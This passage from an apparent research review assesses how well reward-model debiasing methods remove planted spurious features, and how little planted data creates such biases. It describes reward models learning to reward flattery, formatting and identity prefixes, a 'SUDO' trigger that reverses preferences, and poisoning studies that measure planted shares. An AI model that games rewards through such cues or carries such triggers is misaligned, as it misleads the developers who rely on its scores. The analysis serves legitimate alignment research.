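Ng and colleagues separate the planted feature from everything else before they train a reward model. Their method, CARD, uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each text into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the text from them. CARD divides the list into two parts, training one to be statistically independent of the named feature and letting the other vary with it. Because the network must reconstruct the text from both parts together, it can't achieve independence by discarding all the content. The reward model then receives only the independent part as input.

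Their phrase experiment improves on that of Wang and colleagues in two ways. Some of the users' guesses are wrong, so "Yes, you are right." is sometimes false, and the correlation varies at test time. If half the guesses are right, the direction rate in the test sets ranges from 80%, the same as in training, down to 10%.

CARD's worst accuracy across these test sets was 0.63, compared with 0.54 for causal reward modelling and 0.47 for the ordinary reward model, which was slightly below the 0.49 of a model that gave random scores. The ordinary model was sometimes more than 0.15 away from the clean control, while CARD stayed within 0.05 throughout, so the control scored at most 0.68 where CARD scored 0.63. The questions come from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, and the reward models use BERT, a language model far smaller than the Llama models in the other two studies.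 These reward models could probably barely distinguish true answers from false ones, with or without the phrase, and a stronger model might rely on the phrase less.

The comparison was generous to causal reward modelling in one respect, because Ng and colleagues tried five penalty weights and used the one that performed best. That weight was 100, ten times the largest that Wang and colleagues used in their own phrase experiment. It was also the largest of the five, so a still larger weight might have done better.

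### Topics planted by selecting reviews

A topic is harder to isolate than a fixed sentence. The topic experiments build on work by Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), who studied ordinary text classifiers in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*. They had ChatGPT label the topics each review mentioned, ran the labelling twice and kept only the consistent results. To plant a correlation, they kept only the more common sentiment among reviews that mentioned a topic. For example, every remaining Yelp review that mentioned food was positive, while reviews that didn't mention food could be positive or negative.

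To measure bias, they take the model's accuracy on positive reviews that mention the topic and subtract its accuracy on positive reviews that don't. They then calculate the same difference for negative reviews and subtract it from the first. Suppose a model correctly classifies 95% of positive reviews that mention food and 90% of other positive reviews, but 80% of negative reviews that mention food and 90% of other negative reviews. The bias is then 5 − (−10) = 15 points, which means the model is more likely to predict "positive" when a review mentions food.

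In Wang and colleagues' topic experiment, both answers in a pair have the same topic label, so the penalty can't directly remove a bonus for the answer "positive". It acts on the model's confidence instead. A model that has learned "food means positive" tends to score the right answer higher on food reviews than on other reviews, and the conditional penalty reduces that difference.

Wang and colleagues tested three topics on each of the Yelp, IMDB and Amazon review datasets. The table shows their average results for the language models after reinforcement learning. Each cell gives accuracy, then the absolute bias in points.

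| Reviews | Ordinary reward model | Conditional penalty | Unconditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 69.6%, 13.9 | 98.4%, 0.6 | 97.4%, 3.8 |
| IMDB | 74.1%, 18.2 | 59.1%, 6.2 | 87.9%, 11.7 |
| Amazon | 63.2%, 9.9 | 83.3%, 1.8 | 61.8%, 2.3 |

On IMDB, the conditional penalty cut the bias by two thirds but lowered accuracy by 15 points. Random scores would show no bias, so some of the reduction may reflect a worse model. The conditional weight may have been too high on IMDB, where it was 0.3, compared with 0.1 on the other two datasets. The unconditional penalty kept accuracy high on IMDB but left almost two thirds of the bias.

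The Yelp results look much better, but the ordinary model's 69.6% is suspiciously low. Zhou and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small classifier, on the same kind of filtered data without debiasing. It averaged 94.5% accuracy on Yelp with a bias of 4.5 points, and 89.7% on IMDB with a bias of 7.4. The planted correlation alone therefore can't explain why a much larger model did so badly. Something else probably went wrong in training the ordinary model, and the penalised versions may have avoided it for reasons unrelated to the topic.

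The direction of the bias is also odd. Wang and colleagues say they linked each topic to positive reviews, but the ordinary model leaned towards "negative" for four of the nine topics. For service and size, this makes sense if Wang and colleagues used Zhou and colleagues' filtered data, which kept only the negative reviews on those topics. For acting and style, the filtered data kept the positive reviews, so the model leaned against the planted correlation.

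The Amazon result is the most convincing, though it is the least impressive in the table. The unconditional penalty reduced the bias from 9.9 to 2.3 points while accuracy barely changed, so a change in the model's overall quality can't easily explain the reduction.

In Ng and colleagues' experiment with colour and size in shoe reviews, the correlation in the test sets ranged from the one used in training to its complete reversal. CARD's lowest accuracy on these sets was 0.60, compared with 0.31 for the ordinary model and 0.34 for causal reward modelling. They also trained a reward model on both parts of CARD's representation, which restored the topic information, and its lowest accuracy was 0.55. Most of CARD's advantage in accuracy therefore seems to come from the new representation, and only 0.05 from discarding the part tied to the topic. Discarding that part mattered more for bias, which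 fell from 0.42 to 0.15 on average.

### When the feature is hard to label

These experiments are reasonable evidence that a penalty can reduce a reward model's reliance on a feature when someone supplies accurate labels for it. But in each phrase experiment, the researchers tested the exact sentence they had labelled. A model that no longer rewards "Yes, you are right." might still reward "Great point, I completely agree", and a developer would need to know whether it does before relying on the method against flattery. These methods also require someone to name the feature in advance, and *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* objects to them for that reason.

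Even a known feature can be difficult to label. A text search finds every copy of a planted sentence without error, but topics are harder to detect. Zhou and colleagues checked ChatGPT's labels for "service" against human labels in a set of restaurant reviews and found 90.4% accuracy, close to the 92.9% average agreement among five human annotators. Word lists were a poor substitute for such labels. When they masked the ten words most strongly associated with each topic, the bias for music in film reviews fell only from 12.1 to 8.3 points, and the bias for colour in shoe reviews rose from 1.4 to 5.9. Ten words cannot cover all the ways people write about a topic, and presumably cannot cover flattery either.

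Labelling more features may also weaken the protection against each one. The DIR study combined its penalty for the phrase with a second penalty for length, using plants with a 70% direction rate. At 40% coverage, the phrase penalty alone raised accuracy with the phrase on the rejected answers by 6.0 points over the ordinary model, but both penalties together raised it by only 1.8. At 80% coverage, the gain fell less, from 6.5 points to 5.4. A reward model probably has many more than two spurious features, so adding a penalty for each suspected feature may not scale well.

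## Experiments in which the planted feature is hidden from the method

A method that needed no labels for spurious features would avoid these problems, but it would still have to distinguish a planted phrase from a real sign of quality. Preference labels alone can't do this, because both predict which answer people chose. Blind methods therefore rely on an assumption about how spurious features differ from quality. Liu and colleagues introduced RRM in 2024, along with a planted test that later studies adapted. RRM assumes that spurious features are unrelated to the prompt. InfoRM and CausalRM assume that a suitably restricted internal representation will leave such features out of the score.

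### Mixing in answers from other prompts

RRM adds new pairs to the training data. For each prompt, Liu and colleagues combine its two answers with the chosen and rejected answers of two other prompts picked at random. The six answers form 15 pairs. The original pair keeps its label. Eight pairs match an answer to the prompt with an off-topic one, and the on-topic answer is labeled as the better one, even if it was originally rejected. In the last six pairs, both answers are off-topic and the label is a tie, so the model should give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred.

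Suppose a dataset has only three prompts, about stale bread, a squeaking bicycle chain and a wine stain. The chosen bicycle answer opens with "Sure, here is the response:" and no other answer does. That answer appears in one pair in the original data and in 15 pairs after mixing.

| Prompt | Opponents of the marked answer | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle chain | the rejected bicycle answer and four off-topic answers | 5 | 0 | 0 |
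| Stale bread | two bread answers and three off-topic answers | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Wine stain | two stain answers and three off-topic answers | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | | 5 | 4 | 6 |

Previously, a model whose only input was which answer had the phrase would have increased the bonus for the phrase without limit. If a tie counts as half a win, the phrase now has eight wins and seven losses, so the best bonus is ln(8/7), or about 0.13.

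A real reward model soon learns that on-topic answers beat off-topic ones, after which those eight pairs hardly affect the bonus. The original pair then pushes the bonus up, and the six ties push it back towards zero. If the two bicycle answers were otherwise equally good, the best bonus would be ln(4/3), or 0.29. By this reasoning, the ties are mainly what keeps the bonus small. Liu and colleagues also trained a version without ties, but they compared it with the full method only on general answer quality, where the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 fell slightly, from 52.5% to 51.7%. That comparison doesn't show how much the ties matter for a planted phrase.

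Mixing would have expanded the 700,000 original pairs to more than 10 million. To keep training manageable, Liu and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model and ran it on a random half of the new pairs. They kept only the pairs on which its predicted probability differed from the label by at least 0.2. About a third passed, which brought the training set to 2.4 million pairs. The filter helps find biases, because an ordinary model that rewards a phrase will predict a winner in pairs that should tie. However, a tie passes only if the ordinary model gives one answer at least a 70% chance of winning. A bonus smaller than ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 wouldn't by itself keep a tie in the data, so RRM may reduce weak biases less than strong ones.

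The new pairs also don't stop a model from rewarding the phrase only in answers that fit the prompt. Both answers in a tie are off-topic, so this rule would keep them tied, and it would never make an on-topic answer lose to an off-topic one. It would still lower the loss on the original pairs, so it would fit the expanded data better than ignoring the phrase. In use, nearly all the answers that a reward model compares are on-topic, so the model would be as biased as before. Liu and colleagues offer a proof that training on the new pairs removes the influence of prompt-independent features, but the proof doesn't exclude this rule because it depends on the prompt. RRM can work only if reward models learn the simpler, unconditional bonus more readily than the conditional one. That seems plausible for a fixed opening phrase, and the planted test gives some evidence for it.

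### RRM's planted test

Liu and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model and RRM on data with "Sure, here is the response:" planted in a tenth of the chosen answers. They then added the phrase to between 5% and 50% of the candidates in best-of-8 and best-of-64 selection. RRM's picks contained it less often than the ordinary model's. They chart the shares without stating the numbers and describe RRM as more robust.

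In a follow-up experiment, they planted two features together by putting 10% of the chosen answers entirely in bold and then appending an emoji with 10% probability. The candidate answers in the test carried only the emoji, and RRM again picked fewer of the marked ones. This shows that RRM still worked on the emoji when bold text was also planted, but not whether it also removed the bonus for bold text.

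Both results are reassuring about the loophole, since a model that had learned the conditional rule would have kept choosing marked answers. But the tests measured only how often the phrase or emoji appeared in the selected answers, not whether those answers were better.

### Good features that don't depend on the prompt

RRM's assumption also affects features that a reward model should reward. Harmlessness is one, because instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whatever the prompt was. Under RRM's rules, a harmful off-topic answer counts as equal to a harmless one. If the rejected answer to a dangerous request is the harmful one, it also ranks above four off-topic answers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest using a separate safety model to remove such pairs.

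The evidence on how much this matters is contradictory. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, RRM raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. Safety accuracy rose by 5.4 points, while reasoning accuracy fell by 4.0. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) retrained RRM as a baseline for their own method and found the opposite pattern. With a model of the same size, safety accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.0%, and reasoning accuracy rose from 82.9% to 91.4%. With a smaller model, safety accuracy fell by 14 points.

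Differences between Lu and colleagues' version and the original could explain this. They used 70,000 pairs instead of 700,000, and a Bradley-Terry model. Because that model has no label for ties, they penalised the squared difference between the two scores instead, which may have suppressed real differences in safety more than the original tie label did. Whatever the cause, a test with a planted phrase can't detect this problem, because the phrase is a prompt-independent feature that should never be rewarded.

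### Compressing or splitting the representation

InfoRM limits how much information about an answer can reach the score. An ordinary reward model computes the score directly from its internal state after the answer. InfoRM first converts this state into 128 numbers. For each number, the network outputs a mean and a spread, and training draws a random value from the corresponding bell curve. A penalty grows as these curves move away from one fixed curve, the same for every answer. If they all matched it, the numbers would contain no information about the answer. Training should therefore keep only information that lowers the preference loss by more than it raises the penalty.

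CausalRM, the method in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, extends InfoRM by splitting the state into a 128-number part that determines the score and a 512-number part meant to hold everything irrelevant to the reward, such as length or flattery. It applies the compression penalty to both parts, and a small network tries to reconstruct the original state from the two together, so information left out of one part has to go into the other.

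CausalRM also trains an adversary, a small model that learns to predict the preference from the second part. The adversary's updates reach the rest of the network with their sign reversed, so the network learns to make the adversary's predictions worse. Eventually the second part should contain nothing that predicts the preference.

Unlike for RRM, there is no simple explanation of why either method should remove a planted phrase. In the training data for CausalRM's experiment, the phrase predicts the preference very well. There is little reason to expect compression to discard a simple yes-or-no feature that lowers the loss so much. Because the phrase predicts the preference, the adversary should remove it from the second part, and the reconstruction requirement would then favour putting it in the part that determines the score.

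### Results for CausalRM and InfoRM

The planted phrase, "Sure, here is the response:", appeared mostly on chosen answers in training and on a random 30% of all answers in testing. The models tested were the ordinary model, InfoRM, and GoalRM, which trains the internal representation to separate preferred from rejected answers more clearly. The table shows average accuracy for the clean control, then accuracy with the phrase.

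| Method | Test pairs from the training dataset | Four other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 70.6% → 59.2% (−11.4) | 59.7% → 53.9% (−5.8) |
| GoalRM | 71.1% → 62.2% (−8.9) | 60.7% → 56.9% (−3.8) |
| InfoRM | 70.8% → 66.8% (−4.0) | 59.8% → 57.3% (−2.5) |
| CausalRM | 72.3% → 70.6% (−1.7) | 62.3% → 61.2% (−1.1) |

CausalRM lost the least accuracy in both columns. InfoRM also did fairly well, as it had in the DIR study, where its accuracy hardly changed when the phrase was on the rejected answers. Two research groups have now found that compression helped with a planted phrase, though the reason is unclear.

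CausalRM could still be rewarding the phrase even though accuracy fell by only 1.7 points, because in this test a bonus helps on as many pairs as it hurts. If the score gaps between chosen and rejected answers follow a bell curve and a bonus for the phrase caused the whole fall, that bonus would cut accuracy from 72% to about 47% when only the rejected answer has the phrase. It would also raise accuracy to about 90% when only the chosen answer has it, which would offset most of the loss.

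The true bonus may be smaller, because the planted models' different starting point could also have lowered their accuracy. Testing with the phrase only on rejected answers would give a clearer result. GoalRM's 62.2% is exactly what a model with the same clean accuracy would get if it always gave the answer with the phrase a higher reward.

Results on the other four benchmarks vary a lot. The ordinary model lost 12.0 points on MT-Bench, a set of conversations, but only 0.2 on TruthfulQA. On SHP, which consists of Reddit answers, InfoRM lost only 0.4 points, but it started at 50.4%, which is close to chance. CausalRM lost 3.6 points on SHP, more than InfoRM or GoalRM.

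The experimenters also removed parts of CausalRM one at a time. Without the adversary, accuracy with the planted phrase fell by 3.3 points on pairs from the training dataset and by 4.0 on the other benchmarks. But removing the adversary lowered accuracy by almost the same amounts, 3.1 and 4.1 points, on mathematics problems with no planted phrase, so it may simply make the reward model more accurate. Removing the compression penalty on the part that determines the score lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points on pairs from the training dataset, but by 4.1 elsewhere. Removing the penalty on the other part lowered it by 6.7 and 2.2 points, respectively.

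That last result is hard to reconcile with the idea that CausalRM works by moving the phrase into the part it discards. Training a classifier to detect the phrase in each part separately would test this more directly. If the method works as intended, the classifier should detect the phrase only in the discarded part.

### Against methods that know the feature

An appendix to the CausalRM study compares CausalRM with two informed methods, ODIN and the MMD penalty from causal reward modelling. ODIN splits the reward into a quality score and a score for a known feature, originally length. On pairs from the training dataset with the planted phrase, CausalRM reached 70.6%, MMD 67.1% and ODIN 66.7%. On the other benchmarks, CausalRM reached 61.2%, MMD 57.9% and ODIN 57.5%.

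Surprisingly, CausalRM, a blind method, beat ODIN and MMD, which were both given the phrase to remove. Its advantage may come from judging quality better, because it was already 1.7 points more accurate than the ordinary model when the phrase was absent. The comparison has no clean-control results for ODIN or MMD, so it doesn't show how much the phrase reduced their accuracy. InfoRM, at 66.8%, did about as well as both. The safest conclusion is that being given the phrase brought ODIN and MMD no visible advantage in this test. That could be evidence in favour of blind methods, or the informed ones may not have been well tuned.

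The experimenters ran the same comparison for answer length on mathematics problems, and gave ODIN and MMD length as the known feature. CausalRM was again the most accurate, at 70.1% on pairs from the training dataset, against 69.3% for MMD and 68.8% for ODIN. Its scores also varied less with length. When answers were grouped by length, the standard deviation of the groups' average scores was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 for MMD and 0.12 for ODIN. Length is a natural feature, so this is some evidence that CausalRM's advantage isn't confined to one planted phrase.

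### From one family of prefixes to another

Another way to hide a feature is to train against one feature and test on a related one. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) did this with statements about identity in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*. They trained reward models on ordinary preference data with no planted features, then added prefixes such as "I am a woman." or "I am black." to the answers at test time.

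The prefixes had a large effect. One model, trained on answers from a legal advice forum on Reddit, preferred an answer with "I am a woman." to the same answer without it in 98.8% of cases. When only the worse answer had the prefix, the model's accuracy fell 18 points from about 79%. Before this training, the underlying language models differed in which prefixes they preferred, but afterwards their preferences were similar. This suggests that the planted phrase exposed a natural bias that came mainly from the preference data.

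As a remedy, Kumar and colleagues made three copies of each training pair with randomly chosen prefixes and kept the label unchanged. This resembles a balanced plant, because the prefix carries no information about which answer is better. They then trained one model with race prefixes and tested it on gender prefixes, and trained another with gender prefixes and tested it on race prefixes.

The remedy partly transferred to prefixes from the other family, which changed accuracy much less than they did in an ordinary reward model, but more than when training had included that family. This is encouraging, because a developer might know some examples of a bias but not others. However, both families are short statements that begin with "I am" and come at the start of the answer, so the model could have learned to ignore any such opening. Transfer from "I am black." to "I am a woman." doesn't show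 that training against "Yes, you are right." would help with flattery in the middle of an answer.

The training also seems to have overcorrected, replacing a bonus for some prefixes with a penalty. When Kumar and colleagues trained and tested on the same family, the model clearly preferred answers without a prefix. They take this as a sign that the model can recognise irrelevant text, but a model that ignored the prefixes would have had no preference.

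### How blind the tests are

None of the blind methods received the planted phrase as an input, but RRM's test still favours RRM, because a fixed phrase stays the same when RRM moves the answer containing it to another prompt.

RRM does not train the model to stop rewarding agreement with the user, however many pairs it adds. Suppose the marked bicycle answer has no fixed phrase but agrees with the user's mistaken belief that the chain needs cooking oil. Under the bread and wine prompts, the same answer no longer agrees with anything the user said. It counts as agreement only under its own prompt, where it has five wins, no losses and no ties. Success on the planted phrase is therefore very weak evidence that RRM reduces this kind of sycophancy.

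A planted test can also be unfair to a method. The proof by Ng and colleagues for unknown spurious features requires that no such feature influences every annotator, and it treats any feature that does as quality. Experimenters usually insert a phrase without regard to who labelled the pair, so the phrase would appear to influence everyone, and a method built on this theory would keep it. A fair test would plant the phrase in only some annotators' pairs. The result of a blind test therefore depends heavily on whether experimenters plant the feature in a way that fits the method's assumption.

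Five studies also share just two opening phrases. Researchers developing a new method already know these phrases and can see how earlier methods did on them. Even if they never give the phrase to the method, they may discard designs that fail on it and publish the one that works. This makes a well-known phrase a poor substitute for an undiscovered bias.

The names of the tests can also mislead. Liu and colleagues described "Sure, here is the response:" as an artifact, while the CausalRM study uses the same phrase to test for what it calls sycophantic bias. But the phrase doesn't express agreement with the user, and it would fit just as well before an answer telling users they were wrong. The experiment measures reliance on a fixed opening, so a developer who read it as evidence about flattery would be overconfident.

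More varied features would make these tests harder to anticipate. An arbitrary token has no meaning that a language model could have learned beforehand, but using one doesn't make a test blind. For example, *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) includes a reward model whose preferences reverse when the word "SUDO" appears in the prompt, but the paper fits the correction on examples that contain the trigger.

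Planting several features at once would better match the situation of a developer who doesn't know how many biases a model has. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) penalises reliance on several known features in a single training run, including length, vocabulary and sycophancy. But each feature needs its own measure, such as a character count or a rating from GPT-4o. The list even includes GPT-4o's ratings of helpfulness, which a reward model presumably should reward. A blind method wouldn't need such a list, and the bold-and-emoji experiment is a small step towards testing that. A stronger version would combine features that differ in form, such as a closing phrase, a writing habit and a tendency to agree with the user, and measure the reward for each separately.

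## How little planted data is enough

So far, experiments that plant a phrase have put it in at least a tenth of the training pairs, but a reward model can learn a planted feature from far fewer. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) produced a strong preference for bold text with about 500 planted pairs among 71,600. However, the amount needed varies a lot with the feature and how it is planted.

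### Bold text and lists in under 1% of the data

Zhang and colleagues started from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored several answers to each prompt. They kept pairs whose scores differed by more than one point and deleted those that already had the formatting they planned to add. To make the planted pairs, they took answers that contained bold text or a list, made a plain copy of each, and labelled the formatted version as better. For example, both answers might recommend descaling a kettle with vinegar, with "vinegar" in bold only in the chosen one.

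They trained Llama-3-8B for one pass over the mixture, then tested it on 200 pairs for each feature, each pair containing a formatted and a plain version. A model that ignored formatting would prefer the formatted version about half the time.

| Planted pairs | Share of data | Bold version preferred | List version preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| about 100 | 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
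| about 250 | 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| about 500 | 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| about 1,000 | 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

The first 100 list pairs produced most of the effect, and using ten times as many added only 8 points. But for bold, the effect rose only slightly up to 250 pairs, then jumped 22 points.

A win rate can make a smooth change look sudden, so it helps to convert these figures into bonuses. Suppose that stripping the formatting also shifts each score by a random, normally distributed amount, and measure the bonuses in standard deviations of that shift. The two features still respond differently. The bonus for bold goes from 0.19 to 0.28, 0.41 and then 1.17, with the largest increase at the last step, while the bonus for lists goes from 0.03 to 0.57, 0.64, 0.76 and 0.82, with the largest increase at the first.

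The smaller steps may be noise. In another experiment in the same paper, a model trained after deleting the formatted pairs preferred bold 49.0% of the time rather than 57.5%. That 8.5-point difference is as large as the rise from the first 250 bold pairs. Only the late jump for bold and the early jump for lists are clearly larger than that.

Planting 500 bold pairs and 1,000 list pairs together gave win rates of 83.0% for bold and 80.0% for lists, so neither feature dominated. Zhang and colleagues used more list pairs because bold tended to dominate when the amounts were equal.

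### Why a few hundred pairs suffice

Training used batches of 128 pairs, so even at 0.7% each batch contained only about one planted pair on average. These pairs are so effective because only the formatting can explain the label.

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a simplified model that adds up weighted features, training on two answers that differ only in a spurious feature changes only the weight on that feature. The proof covers ties, in which each version wins half the time, but the same reasoning applies when the version with the spurious feature always wins.

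The Bradley-Terry loss also produces a large gradient on such pairs. The size of the gradient with respect to the score gap is one minus the probability that the model gives to the chosen answer. It is 0.5 when the two answers score the same, but only 0.12 when the chosen answer already leads by 2 points, and that smaller gradient is spread across everything that differs between the answers, including any planted phrase. This may be why 500 bold pairs had a large effect, while the flattering phrase in the DIR study had no clear effect at 40% coverage and a 70% direction rate.

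Deleting the naturally formatted pairs also helped, because it left no examples in which a plain answer beat a bold one. The direction rate was therefore 100%, which is infinite on the log-odds scale, so the bonus had no finite optimum.

A few hundred pairs of this kind can also reduce a bias, provided someone knows which feature to edit. Moya and colleagues planted emojis in a safety dataset, mostly in the safe answers, which were always the chosen ones. They trained a small language model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the model to the pairs without a separate reward model. They also added ties between a safe answer with its emojis and the same answer without them. A tie has no effect if the model already scores both versions equally, so they picked the ties with the largest score differences. With 500 of these, the model was 68.4% accurate on test pairs where the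 unsafe answer usually had more emojis, compared with 59.3% with 500 ties picked at random.

### From the reward model to the answers

A win rate of 88% doesn't show how large the bonus for bold is. Best-of-N selection is a harder test because the candidates also differ in quality.

Zhang and colleagues used the reward model trained on both kinds of planted pairs to choose among up to 256 answers from Llama-3-8B. The share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. These increases are modest for so many candidates, unless most of the remaining prompts had no formatted candidate. Both shares also rose when the reward model had no planted pairs, but planting usually made the rise larger.

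Training a language model on the scores had a bigger effect. Zhang and colleagues began with a version of Llama-3-8B that used bold in only 0.4% of its answers. Offline DPO, in which the reward model ranks answers sampled once from the starting model, raised the share to 4.2%. Iterative DPO, which samples new answers from the updated model in each of three rounds, raised it to 26.9%. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that also keeps generating new answers, reached 22.7%. Offline DPO probably had less effect because the starting model rarely used bold, so the reward model had few bold answers to favor. With repeated sampling, the model produces more bold answers as training continues, and these can be reinforced in turn.

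It is hard to say how much of this increase came from the planted pairs, because there is no matching run with the unplanted reward model. The paper does include an earlier model that two of the same researchers helped train from the same starting point, using iterative DPO. That model's reward model had none of these plants, yet it used bold in 41.5% of its answers, so ordinary preference data can evidently have at least as large an effect.

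A standard benchmark wouldn't have revealed the problem. The model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, which GPT-4 judges, rose from 10.2% to 33.1% during iterative DPO. Some of that gain was probably real, but GPT-4 Turbo itself chose the bold version of otherwise identical answers 89.5% of the time.

### The cost of removing the formatting bias

Zhang and colleagues also tested remedies, this time leaving the natural bold text and lists in the training data. Their own remedy, format decoupling, trains two scores whose sum must fit the preference labels. A penalty pushes down the first score's correlation with the number of bold words or list items and pushes up the second's. They then discard the second score.

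The DIR study, *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, reports the same comparison with DIR added. According to the paper, planted bold pairs make up 0.7% of the training data and planted list pairs make up 1.4%. The last four columns give accuracy on RewardBench, excluding test pairs where formatting could have influenced the result.

| Method | Bold preferred | List preferred | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
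|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Deleting formatted pairs | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Format decoupling | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |
| DIR | 51.2% | 52.0% | 93.0% | 80.1% | 89.6% | 92.2% |

All three remedies bring the preference for formatting close to 50%, but with different side effects. Deleting every pair with formatting removed 57% of the data and lowered average accuracy on RewardBench by 6.1 points. Format decoupling left the average slightly higher than before. DIR had the highest average, though it lost 5.3 points on ordinary chat.

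The first three rows match Zhang and colleagues' results to the last digit, so the DIR study probably copied them rather than repeating the planting experiment independently. Only the DIR row is new, and it comes from a newer starting model, Llama-3.1-8B, which could explain some of its lead. The ordinary model's 89.0% and 92.5% probably reflect natural formatting as well as planting, especially for lists, because the same planted data gave 83.0% and 80.0% once the natural formatting was removed.

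How often a feature appears affects the remedy as well as the bias. Format decoupling had trouble with bold text because many training batches contained hardly any bold words, which made the correlation penalty unstable. In the first version, a penalty on bold cut chat accuracy from 98.3% to 84.2%. Zhang and colleagues then grouped the pairs by whether they contained bold and skipped the penalty when none did, which brought accuracy back to 98.0%.

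### Gradual responses and thresholds

Research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants the examples, covers a wider range of planted shares. *PoisonBench* (2024) varied the planted share of a preference dataset from 0.01% to 5% and measured how often the trained language model mentioned a chosen name. The logarithm of that frequency rose roughly linearly with the planted share. For one model, each extra percentage point multiplied the frequency by about six. This curve has no threshold, but it stays near zero at low shares and then climbs steeply, so someone who tested only 1% and 5% could easily think it had one.

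Image classifiers can learn a planted feature from even fewer examples. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed pattern to a few training images from one class. When the pattern was random noise, one to three marked images among at least 50,000 were enough for the network to associate it with that class. Small, localised patterns generally had weaker effects. In their simplified theory, the effect jumps as soon as the fraction of marked examples rises above zero. Reward models may be less sensitive, since they usually see each pair only once, and 100 bold pairs had little visible effect.

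Shuieh and colleagues compared only two doses, 10% and 90%, for three ways of training language models. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the chosen answers, DPO learns from pairs of answers, and KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad. When correct mathematics solutions contained planted words, accuracy barely changed between the two doses. It went from 55.1% to 56.7% with supervised fine-tuning, from 77.5% to 78.1% with DPO, and from 80.2% to 80.7% with KTO.

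These results can't establish a threshold, because there was no 0% control and the test measured whether answers were correct, not whether the models relied on the planted words. A model could put "number" in every solution and still get the sums right. The largest fall came from a different manipulation, which made "no answer" the chosen answer in every affected example of a question about a document. Scores fell from 46.5% to 10.8% with supervised fine-tuning, from 30.7% to 20.0% with KTO and from 30.9% to 28.4% with DPO. Supervised fine-tuning copies the chosen answers, so the model probably learned to decline, which damages it more directly than reliance on a superficial cue.

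### A threshold in tool use

*Spurious Tool Use* gives the clearest threshold. The experimenters used reinforcement learning to train an agent on 500 factual questions, which called for web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which called for Python. They planted a cue, an instruction to put the final answer between tags, mostly in the factual questions. They then added the cue to new mathematics problems and measured how much more often the agent searched the web.

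| Cued training examples paired with search | Extra searches, DeepMath | Extra searches, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 90% | 12.1 points | 9.0 points |
| 80% | 11.7 points | 8.4 points |
| 70% | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |
| 60% | 1.4 points | 0.0 points |
| 50% | 2.1 points | 0.7 points |

The Bradley-Terry loss gives no reason to expect such a sudden drop. Lowering the direction rate from 80% to 70% reduces the optimal bonus from 1.39 to 0.85, still well above zero. But this agent was rewarded for correct final answers instead of being fitted to labelled pairs, so needless searches usually didn't reduce its reward. It could also learn only from actions it had tried. A weak habit of searching after the cue might therefore disappear during training, while a slightly stronger one might be reinforced. This explanation is speculative. The exact threshold is also uncertain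 because each setting had only one training run of 30 steps.

The cue's position also matters. It was in the prompt, which both answers in a preference pair share, so a reward model couldn't favor one answer by giving the cue a fixed bonus.

Even with a perfect correlation, the effect depended on what the cue meant. A line that looked like a reference to a web index increased searches on GSM8K by 39.2 points. A Python notebook header planted on the same kind of factual questions increased searches by only 0.5 points. When the experimenters instead put cues on the mathematics training problems, where the agent barely improved, it didn't learn to link the cues to Python. If reward models behave similarly, a phrase that already suggests agreement may need fewer planted pairs than a meaningless string.

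### Choosing the strength of a plant

Suppose a researcher plants 100 bold pairs, and the ordinary model prefers bold 61% of the time while the debiased model prefers it 58% of the time. Reporting only the 58% would make the debiasing look successful, when there was hardly any planted bias to remove. With 100 list pairs, the ordinary model would have preferred lists 71.5% of the time, so a debiased result of 58% would be much stronger evidence that the method worked. Researchers therefore need to report how strongly the ordinary model relies on the feature at each strength they test.

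Accuracy on clean preference pairs can't replace that measurement. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), another poisoning study, reward models trained with planted pairs were about as accurate on clean pairs as models trained without them.

A single strong plant isn't enough either, because a method may handle strong biases better than weak ones. RRM's filter, for instance, may discard the ties that would correct a bonus below 0.85. It would be more informative to start at zero and increase the strength until the ordinary model's reliance levels off, with several training runs at each step. The bold and list results suggest doing this separately for each feature, because a dose that is too weak for one can nearly saturate another.

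## What theory says about planted and natural features

The number of planted pairs affects how strong a bias becomes, but whether a debiasing method can remove it without damaging the reward model's judgement depends more on how the feature relates to quality. A randomly planted phrase carries no information about quality beyond what the preference label already provides. Length and a confident tone can indicate quality, because longer answers often contain more and people who know a subject tend to sound sure of it.

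### Features that carry real information

If experimenters insert a phrase based on the label alone, then among the chosen answers, those with the phrase are on average just as good as those without it. The phrase is therefore independent of quality given the label. Length probably isn't, because a longer answer has room for an extra step or a warning that the user needed.

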